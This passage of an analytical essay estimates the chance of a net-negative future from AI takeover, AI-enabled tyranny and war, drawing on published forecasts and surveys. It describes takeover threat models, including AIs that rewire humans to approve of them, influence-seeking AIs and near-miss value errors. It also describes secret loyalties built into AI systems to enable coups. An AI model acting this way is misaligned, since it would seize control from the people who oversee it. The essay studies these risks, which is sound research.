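Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include some of the worst cases, such as people whose brains the AI rewired to make them approve of it and people it turned into computer programs against their considered wishes. The survivors should therefore be better off on average than if he had counted everyone with a living body. But an AI that cares only slightly about humans might keep them in a shelter on a ruined planet. Greenblatt also says that survivors could suffer fates as bad as death or worse, for instance if an AI hurts them to carry out a threat against someone else.

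One person who commented on Christiano's 2023 list put the chance of AI takeover at 24% and wrote that in about half of the takeovers they pictured, many humans "end up living pretty reasonable lives". That gives about a 12% chance of a takeover after which many humans live tolerable lives. The other 12% includes the cases where everyone is dead, so it isn't a probability of misery.

These estimates cover only humans, who might be a tiny minority of future minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a published estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. Ten billion human survivors would be one part in 10¹⁵ of that number. If an AI filled even one solar system with minds that can feel, whether the future was net-negative would depend almost entirely on the quality of those minds' lives.

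Greenblatt's 25% estimate for human extinction also covers very different futures. It explicitly disregards any humans the AI might simulate later, so it includes both a lifeless universe and one full of simulated people.

### Would an AI create minds that suffer?

Earlier writers on superintelligence mostly assumed that an AI with worthless goals would produce a future with no value. Sotala and Gloor objected that the value could be negative, just as some fates are worse than death for an individual. They call the worst lasting case a "pan-generational net suffering outcome", in which, of all the people who will ever live, more have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. This is close to a net-negative future, but it counts lives without weighing how good or bad they are. If 60 people have lives worth −1 each and 40 have lives worth +3 each, most people are unhappy but the total value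 is +60.

Stafforini holds the zero-value view. He thinks an uncontrolled AI would probably cause no suffering, and in 2015 he gave only a 5% probability to the statement that human-controlled AI would result in less expected suffering than uncontrolled AI. He expected a human-controlled AI to bring some suffering and much more happiness, and an uncontrolled one to bring hardly any of either, so the 5% does not imply support for AI takeover. On this view, a takeover would waste an enormous opportunity but add almost nothing to the chance of a net-negative future.

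Tomasik disagrees. His essay on future suffering discusses a paperclip maximiser, a standard example of an AI with a pointless goal, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible. He argues that a generally intelligent one would do much more than make paperclips. It would have reason to do science, and might experiment on sentient creatures. It would also need many intelligent robots to run its factories and mines, and scientists and engineers to design them. If the AI is not generally intelligent, he finds it hard to see how it could cause human extinction.

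Simulations could add many more minds. To find out what kinds of aliens exist, a superintelligence might simulate evolution on a vast number of planets, including animals that die painfully soon after birth. It might also simulate wars with its rivals in so much detail that the simulated fighters can suffer.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), Tomasik adds that when machines work, somebody is still doing the work, though people wrongly think of it as free. He expects workers at least as intelligent as humans to have "rich inner lives". They might even find their work tiring, since a mind that keeps track of its own effort is less likely to waste resources on a hopeless task.

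Whether these workers could suffer depends partly on what suffering is. Tomasik judges consciousness mainly by what a system does, with little weight on what it is made of. Stafforini thinks this view makes suffering depend on whether we decide to care about it, and he rejects that idea. They also differ on type-A physicalism, roughly the view that explaining everything a brain does would leave nothing about consciousness to explain. Tomasik gives it a 69% chance of being true, while Stafforini gave it 25%.

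That difference alone doesn't justify Stafforini's conclusion. Someone can believe that consciousness is a further fact and still expect any mind that plans and models itself as we do to be conscious. Tomasik thinks consciousness probably helps with planning, which would make it fairly common among intelligent beings. "No suffering at all" is also a strong prediction for a civilisation with trillions of minds, because it would be false if even a small proportion of them were sentient.

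Tomasik gives reasons to expect many minds after a takeover, and some suffering among them, but doesn't show that the bad in their lives would outweigh the good, as a net-negative future requires. Sotala and Gloor point out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, so an AI might find it useful for the same purpose. But pleasure also guides behaviour, and an indifferent AI would have no obvious reason to prefer either.

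In the table of beliefs on his website, Reducing Suffering, Tomasik now gives 52% to the statement that human-controlled AI would in expectation cause less suffering than uncontrolled AI, down from 65% when Stafforini copied the table in 2015. Like his 72% for colonisation, the 52% leaves out happiness. It also leaves out the total amount of suffering, since the statement would be true whether human-controlled and uncontrolled AI caused 99 and 100 units of suffering or 1 and 2. A person could therefore agree with the 52% and think that takeover almost always leads to a net-negative future, or almost never.

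### Goals that are almost right

The 52% may be this low because attempts to give AI human values can go wrong, even though an AI under human control should be kinder than one that cares only about paperclips. An AI with slightly wrong human values might create many more beings like us than a paperclip maximiser would, and so cause more suffering. Tomasik calls these cases "near misses" in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering.

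In Tomasik's extreme example, SignFlip, engineers give an AI a perfect description of what humans value, V, and tell it to maximise V. A single error changes V to −V, so the AI creates the worst world that V can describe. The more accurately the engineers have described human values, the worse the result. Tomasik calls this a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic, because error-correcting memory and independent checks should catch such a fault. But small errors do sometimes reverse a message. In 2016 an aide to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign described a fraudulent email as "legitimate" when he had meant to write "illegitimate", which helped hackers get into the campaign chairman's account.

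MisconfiguredMinds, his second example, is slightly more realistic. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but the brains it builds are slightly abnormal, so the creatures suffer from severe depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the AI isn't trying to make anyone suffer, each mind would suffer far less than in SignFlip. The future could still be net-negative, because the AI would have created an enormous population with lives not worth living.

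Giving the AI better values could make this worse. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a computer might simulate 28 cows with the computing power needed for one person. Many animal advocates value a cow at more than a twenty-eighth of a human. If they persuaded the AI's designers to include cows and the AI then simulated the minds incorrectly, the result could contain more suffering, by the advocates' own standards, than a future full of humans.

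Research on giving AI human values could therefore raise or lower the risk of a near miss. With no such research there is almost no risk, because nobody has aimed the AI at human values, and perfect research would also remove it. The risk peaks somewhere in between, and Tomasik does not know which side of the peak we are on. He also lists reasons why near misses may be no worse than other outcomes. An AI with roughly human values might know enough to avoid the most extreme agony, while a paperclip maximiser would have no such inhibition. The near-miss AI might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it.

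Near misses could affect the expected amount of suffering much more than the probability of a net-negative future. Tomasik supposes that the default future would contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, and that SignFlip would produce the maximum. If SignFlip had a 1-in-100,000 chance of happening, it would contribute ten times as much expected suffering as the default future, but it would add only 0.001 percentage points to the probability that the future is net-negative. MisconfiguredMinds matters more for that probability because it seems easier to bring about.

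Greenblatt expects many people to survive a takeover because the AI will probably care about them a little, but an AI that cares a little about humans could also have goals that are a near miss. The reader who put the chance of such caring at 10–15% made the same point. They guessed that if some human-related goals did survive in the AI, then 99% of the time (a number they called made up) it would create something like crude simulated humans who praise it all day. Such beings might be happy or miserable, or might feel nothing at all.

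Even an AI that copied current human values perfectly could cause great suffering. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (2026), Jon Leighton and David Veldran list ways this might happen, such as expanding factory farming or copying lives that contain severe, chronic suffering. For misaligned AI, they include suffering as a side effect of other goals and suffering that the AI inflicts on purpose, to make people obey or to retaliate. Two other entries, killing humans who are in the way and eliminating all sentient life for supposedly benevolent reasons, would be catastrophes but would not make the long-term future net-negative. Their list widens the range of outcomes to consider, but it gives no probabilities and so doesn't help estimate how likely a net-negative future is.

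### A rough range for the second factor

Since nobody in this debate has given a direct estimate of the second factor, it helps to see how the disagreements would affect one. Let s be the chance that the AI creates a large population of sentient minds, b the chance that the bad outweighs the good in their lives, and h the chance, if it creates no such population, that the humans and animals left behind have more bad than good in their lives overall. Then

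P(net-negative | takeover) = s × b + (1 − s) × h

The table sets b at 50%, in line with Tomasik's doubt about whether a random collection of minds would be happy or unhappy. The values of s are illustrative, with 5% close to Stafforini's view and 90% close to Tomasik's. For h, the table uses 0%, which would follow if nobody survived or the survivors did well, and 25%, which would follow if survivors were miserable in a third of the takeovers that leave any in Greenblatt's estimate. The last two columns multiply the results by a 25% chance of takeover, which was the median answer to a broader question in the 2026 survey.

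| Chance of many sentient minds (s) | Net-negative given takeover, h = 0% | Net-negative given takeover, h = 25% | Takeover and net-negative, h = 0% | Takeover and net-negative, h = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 26% | 0.6% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% | 6.3% | 9.4% |
| 90% | 45% | 48% | 11% | 12% |

If the AI probably creates no sentient minds, the result depends mostly on how the survivors live, and raising h from 0% to 25% makes the result ten times as large. Those futures would be only slightly net-negative, since they would contain billions of unhappy beings rather than 10²⁵. If the AI probably does create sentient minds, how the survivors live barely affects the result.

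The 25% estimate for takeover affects the results less than the attention it gets might suggest. Replacing it with 14% or 50%, the survey's lower and upper quartiles, changes every result by a factor of two or less. With h at 0%, raising the estimate for sentient minds from 5% to 90% changes the result by a factor of 18.

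## How much do misuse of AI and war add?

Humans could keep control of AI and still get a terrible future if the few who control it are cruel or don't care about anyone else. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that the worst futures may come from AI that faithfully does what its owner wants. War could help such people gain power, and it could also directly cause enormous suffering.

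### How a tyranny could become permanent

Totalitarian regimes have mostly been short-lived. In a post on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and life in China became more normal after Mao's death. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived or had only been so by luck.

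*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good, lists three forces that have ended or softened totalitarian regimes: foreign enemies, resistance at home and the death of the leader. AI could weaken all three.

A state with much better AI than its rivals could conquer them, or threaten them until they gave in. It could then watch everyone else for technology that might challenge it. If it ruled the whole world, no foreign army would be left to defeat it.

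At home, surveillance and reliable lie detection could expose a resistance movement before it became dangerous. Autonomous weapons would fire on a country's own people, which soldiers sometimes refuse to do. Rose Hadshar argues in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* (2025) that rulers might not need the public's cooperation at all. Today, anyone who attempts something very large has to persuade many people to go along with it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. If AI did all the work and fighting, strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing. Governments would also lose a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and contented, which is that such people pay more tax.

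A dictatorship might outlast the dictator's death. He could instruct an AI to keep enforcing his wishes, and error-correcting software and spare copies could stop the AI's goals from drifting. He might also avoid death by copying his mind onto a computer. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has both this technology and obedient AI.

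Hadshar describes several ways a small group could get this far. Engineers might train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. A company might give its systems a secret loyalty to its chief executive, which those systems would then build into their successors. Or someone might hack into many military systems at once. The force could be small, since a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army to stay out.

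Seizing one government is still far from ruling the world, and there are reasons to think power will remain spread out. Several companies and countries may develop equally good AI. Almost everyone would lose from a permanent dictatorship, including most people who are powerful now. A would-be dictator might also worry that the AI would turn on him.

However, a regime could become permanent in one large country without conquering the others. It could buy, copy or steal the technology instead of inventing it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* takes this possibility seriously and cites a Metaculus forecast of a 74% chance that no single actor will dominate after transformative AI arrives.

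### Would it be worse than extinction?

A permanent tyranny could hold billions of people for thousands of years. If their lives contained more bad than good overall, this would be worse than extinction, which leaves nobody to suffer, and the longer the tyranny lasted, the worse it would be.

North Korea gives some idea of what such lives could be like. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that most of its 26 million people live in misery, nearly half are malnourished, and the state runs camps where it tortures and executes prisoners. If the whole world lived like this permanently, many people would call the future net-negative even counting only human lives.

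A regime that could never lose power might behave differently, though. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its national income on its army and nuclear programme, and it uses the camps to crush dissent. A ruler with no possible rivals would have no practical need for either. Hadshar gives this as one reason such a future might be all right, along with the enormous wealth that AI could create and the chance that whoever ends up in charge means well. She doesn't find these reasons very convincing, and she notes that spite and fanaticism would remain motives for cruelty.

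The argument about rivals still matters for the probability of a net-negative future. Dictators do many of their worst things to stay in power. If a permanent dictator no longer needed to do such things, most people's lives would depend on what he wanted for its own sake. A vain and selfish ruler might leave billions of people powerless but comfortable. That could well be an existential catastrophe, but the future would be net-negative only if other beings suffered enough to outweigh those comfortable lives.

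80,000 Hours suggests that an oppressive state could deny digital minds, if they exist, any rights and use them for national goals in ways that make them suffer. They might greatly outnumber the citizens, so a dictatorship could be pleasant for every human in it and still be net-negative, though so could a democracy that treated digital minds the same way.

### Malevolent leaders

Althaus and Baumann worry most about rulers who want others to suffer, or who at least don't mind. They describe malevolence in terms of four personality traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

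- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends
- narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration
- psychopathy: callousness, with little empathy or guilt
- sadism: pleasure in causing pain

Hitler, Stalin and Mao seem to have had several of these traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and is said to have watched the film repeatedly. People with these traits often want power badly, and ruthlessness may help them get it.

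A malevolent leader with advanced technology might ignore warning signs and release an AI that nobody can control, so some of the risk from malevolence is also part of the risk of AI takeover. He would probably also be more willing to make threats and less interested in compromise. If he were a sadist, the technology would let him cause more suffering than any earlier tyrant could have. If he gained permanent control of the world, nobody would be left to restrain him.

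The weak point of the argument is the link between personality and atrocities. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain the great massacres better than the leaders' personalities do. Historians may also notice signs of cruelty mainly in leaders who turned out to be mass murderers. Althaus and Baumann accept that the evidence is fairly weak and say they are only somewhat confident. In support of the link, they point to autocrats such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power and used it comparatively well.

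This objection is weaker against a permanent dictatorship run by AI. Stalin needed officials, guards and informers, so a historian can reasonably ask how much of the terror was due to him. If AI systems carried out every order, the ruler's character would explain nearly everything the regime did. Hadshar adds that someone willing to seize power by force is quite likely to have other bad traits, so we can't assume the ruler would be an average person.

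### Fanatics

People who aren't sadists can also want others to suffer if they believe the victims deserve it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines a fanatic by three characteristics: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including extreme violence. A sadist might be satisfied with a limited number of victims, but *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* points out that a fanatic's "wrongdoers" may be everyone who doesn't share the ideology, which is most of humanity.

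*Long term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and attributes 69% of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. These figures depend on who counts as a fanatic, and the researchers say they are unsure about many of their classifications. In the comments, an Indonesian doctoral student cited the massacres of 1965–66, in which 500,000 to a million people died with Western encouragement, as a case where a liberal ideology went along with mass killing. One of the essay's authors replied that fanatical anti-communism was largely to blame. Another reader thought this reply came close to defining the problem away, since Marxists make the same excuse for Stalin.

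The researchers also surveyed people in six countries about punishment. They asked whether humans should create hell if it didn't exist, how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and what share of humanity deserves such pain forever. They counted the respondents who said humans should create hell, answered "forever" to the second question, and put the share at 1% or more. These made up 11–14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

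This result makes it harder to believe that only a handful of people wish for endless punishment, but it doesn't show what share of people would really build a hell. Of the 3,082 people surveyed, only 1,084 met the criteria for inclusion. They came from online samples that don't represent their countries, many gave inconsistent answers, and being vindictive in a questionnaire has no consequences. Still, if AI made one person extremely powerful, even a few per cent chance that this person held such views would be worrying.

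Most fanatics are far from having that kind of power. The essay gives a rough guess of 500 million to a billion fanatics, but it lists only three states as clearly fanatical: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Those states together have about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics also tend to be bad at forming alliances and admitting mistakes, which puts them at a disadvantage in science. They are more likely to gain control of advanced AI by taking over a country that already has it than by winning a race to develop it.

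Fanatics might also hold on to a small part of the future forever. The essay warns that they could cause astronomical suffering with control of just 1% of the accessible universe. That would be an s-risk, but it would not usually make the whole future net-negative. If the other 99% had an average value of +1 per unit of space, the fanatics' share would need an average below −99 to bring the total under zero. Someone who thinks extreme agony is hundreds of times as bad as ordinary happiness is good could believe this would happen, but someone who weighs them about equally probably would not.

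### Estimates for lasting tyranny

Caplan gave the best-known estimate, a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. It comes from his book chapter on the totalitarian threat, which he quoted in a post on Econlib (2008). The estimate covers a period ten times as long as the estimates for the present century that people sometimes compare it with. If the risk were the same in every century, it would come to about 0.5% per century. Anyone who expects AI to make such a regime possible soon would put more of the risk in the near future.

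He also gave conditional probabilities, which 80,000 Hours reproduces. If the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the thousand years, his estimate drops from 5% to 0.1%. If it falls to one, the estimate rises to 25%. These numbers imply that he gave a single world state a chance of at most about 20%, since a 20% chance of a world state with a 25% risk would account for the whole 5%. With cheap genetic screening for personality, his estimate is 3% if parents are free to choose and 10% if governments regulate it heavily. None of these conditions involves AI.

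80,000 Hours has its own rough calculation for roughly the next century:

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Future technology, particularly AI, makes it possible to entrench a regime | 25% |
| A leader or group tries to do it | 25% |
| They gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed | 5% |
| All three | About 0.3% |

80,000 Hours acknowledges that the result is very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling all three probabilities would multiply it by eight, to 2.5%. The second step, the chance that someone tries, looks low because about half the world's countries are autocracies and a single ambitious ruler would be enough. If someone was certain to try, the total would be 1.25%. The 5% chance of success is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the 0.3% total doesn't make resistance unnecessary.

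Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, estimates a much higher 10% chance that someone uses AI to carry out a coup over the next 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. The interview dates from July 2025, when it appeared as Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (2025). A coup could fail within weeks or affect only one country, so the 10% would be consistent with the 0.3% if about one coup in thirty led to permanent rule.

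Ord's list of risks has no separate figure for dystopia. According to Aird's *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Ord grouped dystopian scenarios with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments as "other" human-made risks. He gave the whole group a 1-in-50 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. His 1-in-10 estimate for "unaligned" AI might also cover a dictatorship based on AI. Ord discusses deliberate misuse of AI but doesn't make clear whether the estimate includes it.

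| Estimate | What it measures | Time span | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan, 2008 | World totalitarian government that lasts at least 1,000 years | Begins within 1,000 years | 5% |
| 80,000 Hours | A leader or group permanently entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century | 0.3% |
| Davidson, 2025 | AI-enabled coup, whether or not it lasts | 30 years | 10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from dystopia or several unrelated risks | By 2120 | 2% |
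| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity spoils its future without AI takeover or extinction, for example through a permanent dystopia | Within ten years of powerful AI | 15% |

None of these is an estimate of the probability of a net-negative future. As with takeover, each must be multiplied by the chance that such a world would be bad on balance. If that chance were 50%, the 80,000 Hours figure would add about 0.16 percentage points to the probability of a net-negative future and Caplan's would add 2.5. Christiano's would add 7.5, but his category is so broad that 50% may be too high. Davidson's 10% must also be multiplied by the chance that a coup would lead to lasting rule over most of humanity. If that chance were one in ten, his figure would add half a percentage point, again assuming a 50% chance that such a world would be bad on balance.

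### War that ends civilisation

Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at 5%, and the chance that such a war would end human potential at 2%. He multiplied these to get 0.1%, a lower figure than he had expected before he researched his book. The 5% and 2% estimates, and most of the others below, are in Aird's database.

Unrecoverable collapse probably makes up more of Ord's 2% than extinction does. Luke Oman co-wrote a 2007 paper that included a scenario with 150 million tonnes of black carbon in the atmosphere, and he put the chance that nobody would survive that scenario at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Even the higher figure is 200 times smaller than 2%. The two men may simply disagree, but if both are about right, nearly all of the risk Ord had in mind comes from outcomes in which some people survive.

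Survivors could have miserable lives, but by Ord's estimate this adds little to the probability of a net-negative future. Even if every such war led to a collapse, and every collapse to a future with more bad than good, that probability would rise by only 0.1 percentage points. Total misery would also be much smaller than under a tyranny that spread through space, since a ruined civilisation would probably support few people.

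Older estimates are higher. At a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, the median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 4% from all wars, including civil wars, and 1% from nuclear wars. The nuclear war figure is ten times Ord's, although it counts only extinction and covers a slightly shorter time. These medians are now mainly of historical interest.

| Estimate | What it measures | Time span | Number |
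|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction from wars, including civil wars | By 2100 | 4% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction from nuclear wars | By 2100 | 1% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from nuclear war | 100 years | 0.005% |
| Ord, 2020 | Full-scale nuclear war, whatever follows | Next century | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from nuclear war | By 2120 | 0.1% |
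| Denkenberger, 2018 | Share of humanity's future potential lost to the risk of full-scale nuclear war | Each year | 0.29% |
| Sandberg, 2018, adapting Denkenberger | The same | Each year | 0.051% |

David Denkenberger's estimate is by far the most pessimistic in the table, although the number looks small. If the same loss recurred every year for a century, the future would lose about 25% of its potential, or about 5% in Anders Sandberg's version of the model. Denkenberger estimated the damage from a survey he sent to 31 researchers, of whom seven replied, including himself. His result measures lost value, so a war that left humanity alive and happy but much less ambitious could count as a large loss.

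Each row in the table covers a war, extinction, collapse or lost potential, but none gives the chance that war leads to a net-negative future.

### War that makes other catastrophes likelier

Ord thinks war matters more for its effect on other risks than for its direct risk. He guessed that something like a tenth of existential risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war" over the next hundred years. Since he put the total at about 1 in 6, a tenth is about 1.7 percentage points, or 17 times his estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war.

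War could have this effect because it makes the use of biological weapons more likely, speeds up arms races and destroys the trust that countries need to agree on safety rules. In Hadshar's example of how war could lead to misuse, armies that fear defeat may rush to deploy autonomous weapons without proper safeguards, and whoever secretly controls those weapons could then use them for a coup.

The 1.7 points are already part of Ord's 1 in 6. Most of them presumably come from AI and engineered pandemics, which he rated among the highest risks, so adding them to separate estimates for those risks would count the same catastrophes twice. If war raised every risk on his list by the same proportion, unaligned AI would account for about one of the 1.7 points. If a quarter to a half of those AI catastrophes led to a net-negative future, great-power war would account for 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points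 of the probability of such a future. A good estimate for AI takeover should already include all of that.

Preventing a great-power war might also remove much less than a tenth of the risk, because peace between the great powers is partly a sign that the world is well run. A war can even have some good effects later. Althaus and Baumann mention the argument that the Second World War made the world more stable in the long run by leading to the United Nations.

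### Threats and revenge

Extinction and collapse are mostly unintended results of war, since few leaders want them. War leads to extreme suffering more directly when someone inflicts it deliberately, to force an opponent to give in or to punish one who didn't.

Both sides lose a lot in a war, so there is nearly always a deal that both would prefer. Suppose two powers quarrel over something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. If they agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning, war is worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. Any division that gives the first between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. But if the second wrongly believes that its own chance of winning is 65%, it will demand at least 55. The first still wants at least 50, and these demands add up to more than the 100 available, so they fight.

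Overconfidence of this kind is one of the causes of war in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which argues that fanatics make four of the five worse. Fanatics are overconfident because they believe God or history is on their side. They regard some things as sacred and refuse to trade them for anything. The rulers they produce don't suffer the harms of war themselves. Other people believe their threats more readily than their promises, so it is hard to reach an agreement with them. Fanaticism seems to make little difference to the fifth cause, which is that each side hides its real strength and bluffs.

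Advanced AI could make the threats themselves much worse. A weak power that couldn't conquer its neighbour could threaten to create a vast number of suffering digital minds unless the neighbour gave way. This would work best against people who care about such minds. If the neighbour refused, the weak power would have to carry out the threat or lose credibility. A ruler might hand the decision to an AI that always carries out its threats, which would make the threat more believable and prevent the ruler from backing down later. Althaus and Baumann see a similar danger in AI systems that pick up malevolent people's readiness to make threats.

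Revenge is harder to prevent than harm from threats, because the person who takes revenge isn't bargaining. A threat does no harm if everyone heeds it, and there is no use in continuing to carry one out after the dispute ends. But someone who believes that enemies deserve to suffer forever has no reason to stop after winning. Of all the ways war could lead to a bad future, a victory by someone this hateful is the most likely to make the future net-negative, because the winner could decide what happens everywhere.

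The risk of threats and revenge is hard to estimate because it depends on how many powers there are, whether they can defend themselves, how well they understand each other and what their leaders believe. There has also never been a war between states with superintelligent AI. Like near misses, threats could add far more to the expected amount of suffering than to the chance of a net-negative future.

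Hadshar accepts that a single world power would remove the risk of great-power war, since it would have no equals to fight. But it would also have no foreign enemies, who have brought down many tyrants in the past. Caplan puts the chance of a thousand-year tyranny at 5% overall and 25% if there is a single world state. That difference of 20 percentage points is about twelve times the reduction in existential risk that Ord expects from a century without great-power war, though Caplan's figure covers a much longer period.

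## How are the pathways combined into one number?

Calculating the probability of a net-negative future requires multiplying the probability of each pathway by the chance that the future is net-negative if that pathway happens, then adding the results without double-counting futures that involve more than one pathway. Simply adding Caplan's 5% for a thousand-year tyranny to a 25% chance of AI takeover would include some worlds worth living in and might count some worlds twice.

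The pathways must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future. One of them therefore has to be the branch in which there is no catastrophe and humans stay in charge, since the future could be net-negative there too. If N stands for a net-negative future, T for takeover, M for misuse, W for war and O for none of these, then

P(N) = P(T) × P(N | T) + P(M) × P(N | M) + P(W) × P(N | W) + P(O) × P(N | O)

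where P(T), P(M), P(W) and P(O) add up to 100%.

### An invented example

All the numbers in the next table are invented. The table compares an optimist and a pessimist who give each pathway the same probability and disagree only about how likely the future is to be net-negative after each one.

| Pathway | Chance of the pathway | Optimist: net-negative if it happens | Adds | Pessimist: net-negative if it happens | Adds |
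|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 20% | 5% |
| Misuse | 5% | 20% | 1% | 60% | 3% |
| War | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| None of these | 68% | 1% | 0.68% | 30% | 20.4% |
| Total | 100% | | About 2% | | 29% |

The pessimist's total is almost 14 times the optimist's, although both use the same pathway probabilities. About 70% of the pessimist's total comes from the last branch, in which nothing usually called a catastrophe happens. Replacing only the pessimist's 30% for that branch with the optimist's 1% would lower the pessimist's total from 29% to about 9%, and the opposite change would raise the optimist's total from 2% to about 22%.

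The probability of takeover, which people argue about most, hardly affects either forecaster's total. If both doubled it to 50% and took the extra 25 points from the last branch, the optimist's total would stay the same, because the optimist gives a 1% chance of a net-negative future with or without takeover. The pessimist's total would fall from 29% to 26.5%, because the pessimist thinks a net-negative future is more likely if humans stay in charge (30%) than if AI takes over (20%). Moving probability from one branch to another changes the total by the amount moved times the difference between the two branches' conditional chances. A forecaster who thought takeover almost always led to a net-negative future would therefore get a very different result from the same change.

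"None of these" also includes human extinction from an engineered pandemic. Ord gives that kind of catastrophe about a 1-in-30 chance by 2120. If the pessimist moved 3 points from this branch to a new one for extinction, with a conditional chance of zero, the total would fall by 0.9 points. This correction is small, but worth making for someone who thinks extinction from other causes is likely.

### Counting the same future twice

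The pathways overlap. For example, a dictator might seize power with an AI that later turns on him. That would be both misuse and takeover, and a forecaster who estimates the two separately will probably count it in both.

In the invented example, suppose the AI ends up in charge in 2 of the 5 percentage points for misuse, and the 25% for takeover already includes those cases. The chance of misuse without takeover is then 3%, and the last branch should be 70% instead of 68%. The pessimist's total barely changes, from 29% to 28.4%. The optimist's total falls by nearly a fifth, from about 2.1% to 1.8%, because misuse accounted for almost half of it.

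Forecasts by the group Samotsvety show how large the overlap can be. In October 2024, seven of its forecasters estimated the chance that various calamities would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. They gave 23% to war, 22% to a natural pandemic, 12% to a third world war and 10% to AI. An event counted under every heading it fitted, so an attack with an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

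That is a reasonable way to set up the questions, but it means the answers shouldn't be added together. All the rows in the table sum to about 98%. "War" already includes a world war and a US civil war, and without those two rows the sum is about 85%. That is still far too high for the chance of at least one calamity, because several could happen in the same decade. If the remaining calamities were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 61%, and it would be lower if they tend to happen together.

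The forecasters noticed the problem with AI and war. One of them gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years. If it arrived, this forecaster expected a 60% chance of a war on that scale, because of the instability it would bring, and otherwise about 25%. The overall chance of such a war is then

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 39%

In a comment on the AI question, apparently the same person uses the same 40% chance of superintelligence and puts the chance of a million deaths from AI at 70% if it arrives and 20% if it doesn't. The combined estimate is also 40%, and it explicitly includes wars fought with AI. Adding the two answers would give 79%, but they overlap because many of the deaths would be in the same wars. Another comment says it is unclear whether wars caused by AI belong in the AI row.

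None of these forecasts could be used directly in the formula. A million deaths, about one person in 8,000, would be terrible but usually wouldn't decide humanity's long-term future.

A forecaster can avoid double counting by sorting futures either by how they end or by how they begin. Misuse that ends in AI takeover counts only as takeover under the first rule and only as misuse under the second. Both rules give the same total if the forecaster also applies the chosen rule to the conditional chances. The total may be wrong if P(T) comes from a source that uses one rule and P(N | T) comes from a source that uses the other, or whose rule is unstated.

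### Five kinds of AI catastrophe

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett tried to keep the pathways apart in their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these was to be the explanation:

- "Superintelligence": a single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
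- Influence-seeking AIs: training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Easy-to-measure goals: AIs pursue these instead of what people really care about, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- War: people fight a war that ends in existential catastrophe, which would not have happened without developments in AI.
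- Misuse: one or more actors intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe.

The second and third scenarios come from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. There was also an option for other scenarios.

To prevent double counting, the third scenario excluded cases where either of the first two also happened, and misuse excluded cases that belonged under war. The organisers still acknowledged in the comments that the scenarios overlapped. For example, the war scenario has no clause for a war that ends in AI takeover, so respondents had to decide whether the weapons or the AI had caused the catastrophe. It is also unclear whether the easy-to-measure goals scenario counts as takeover, because people might hand over their influence bit by bit, through ordinary commercial decisions, without any AI trying to take it.

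The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and "other scenarios" had the highest median, 20%. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. The Samotsvety forecasters similarly gave 21% to "the unexpected". A formula with branches only for takeover, misuse and war might therefore leave out a lot of what could go wrong, or count it in the branch where nothing goes wrong.

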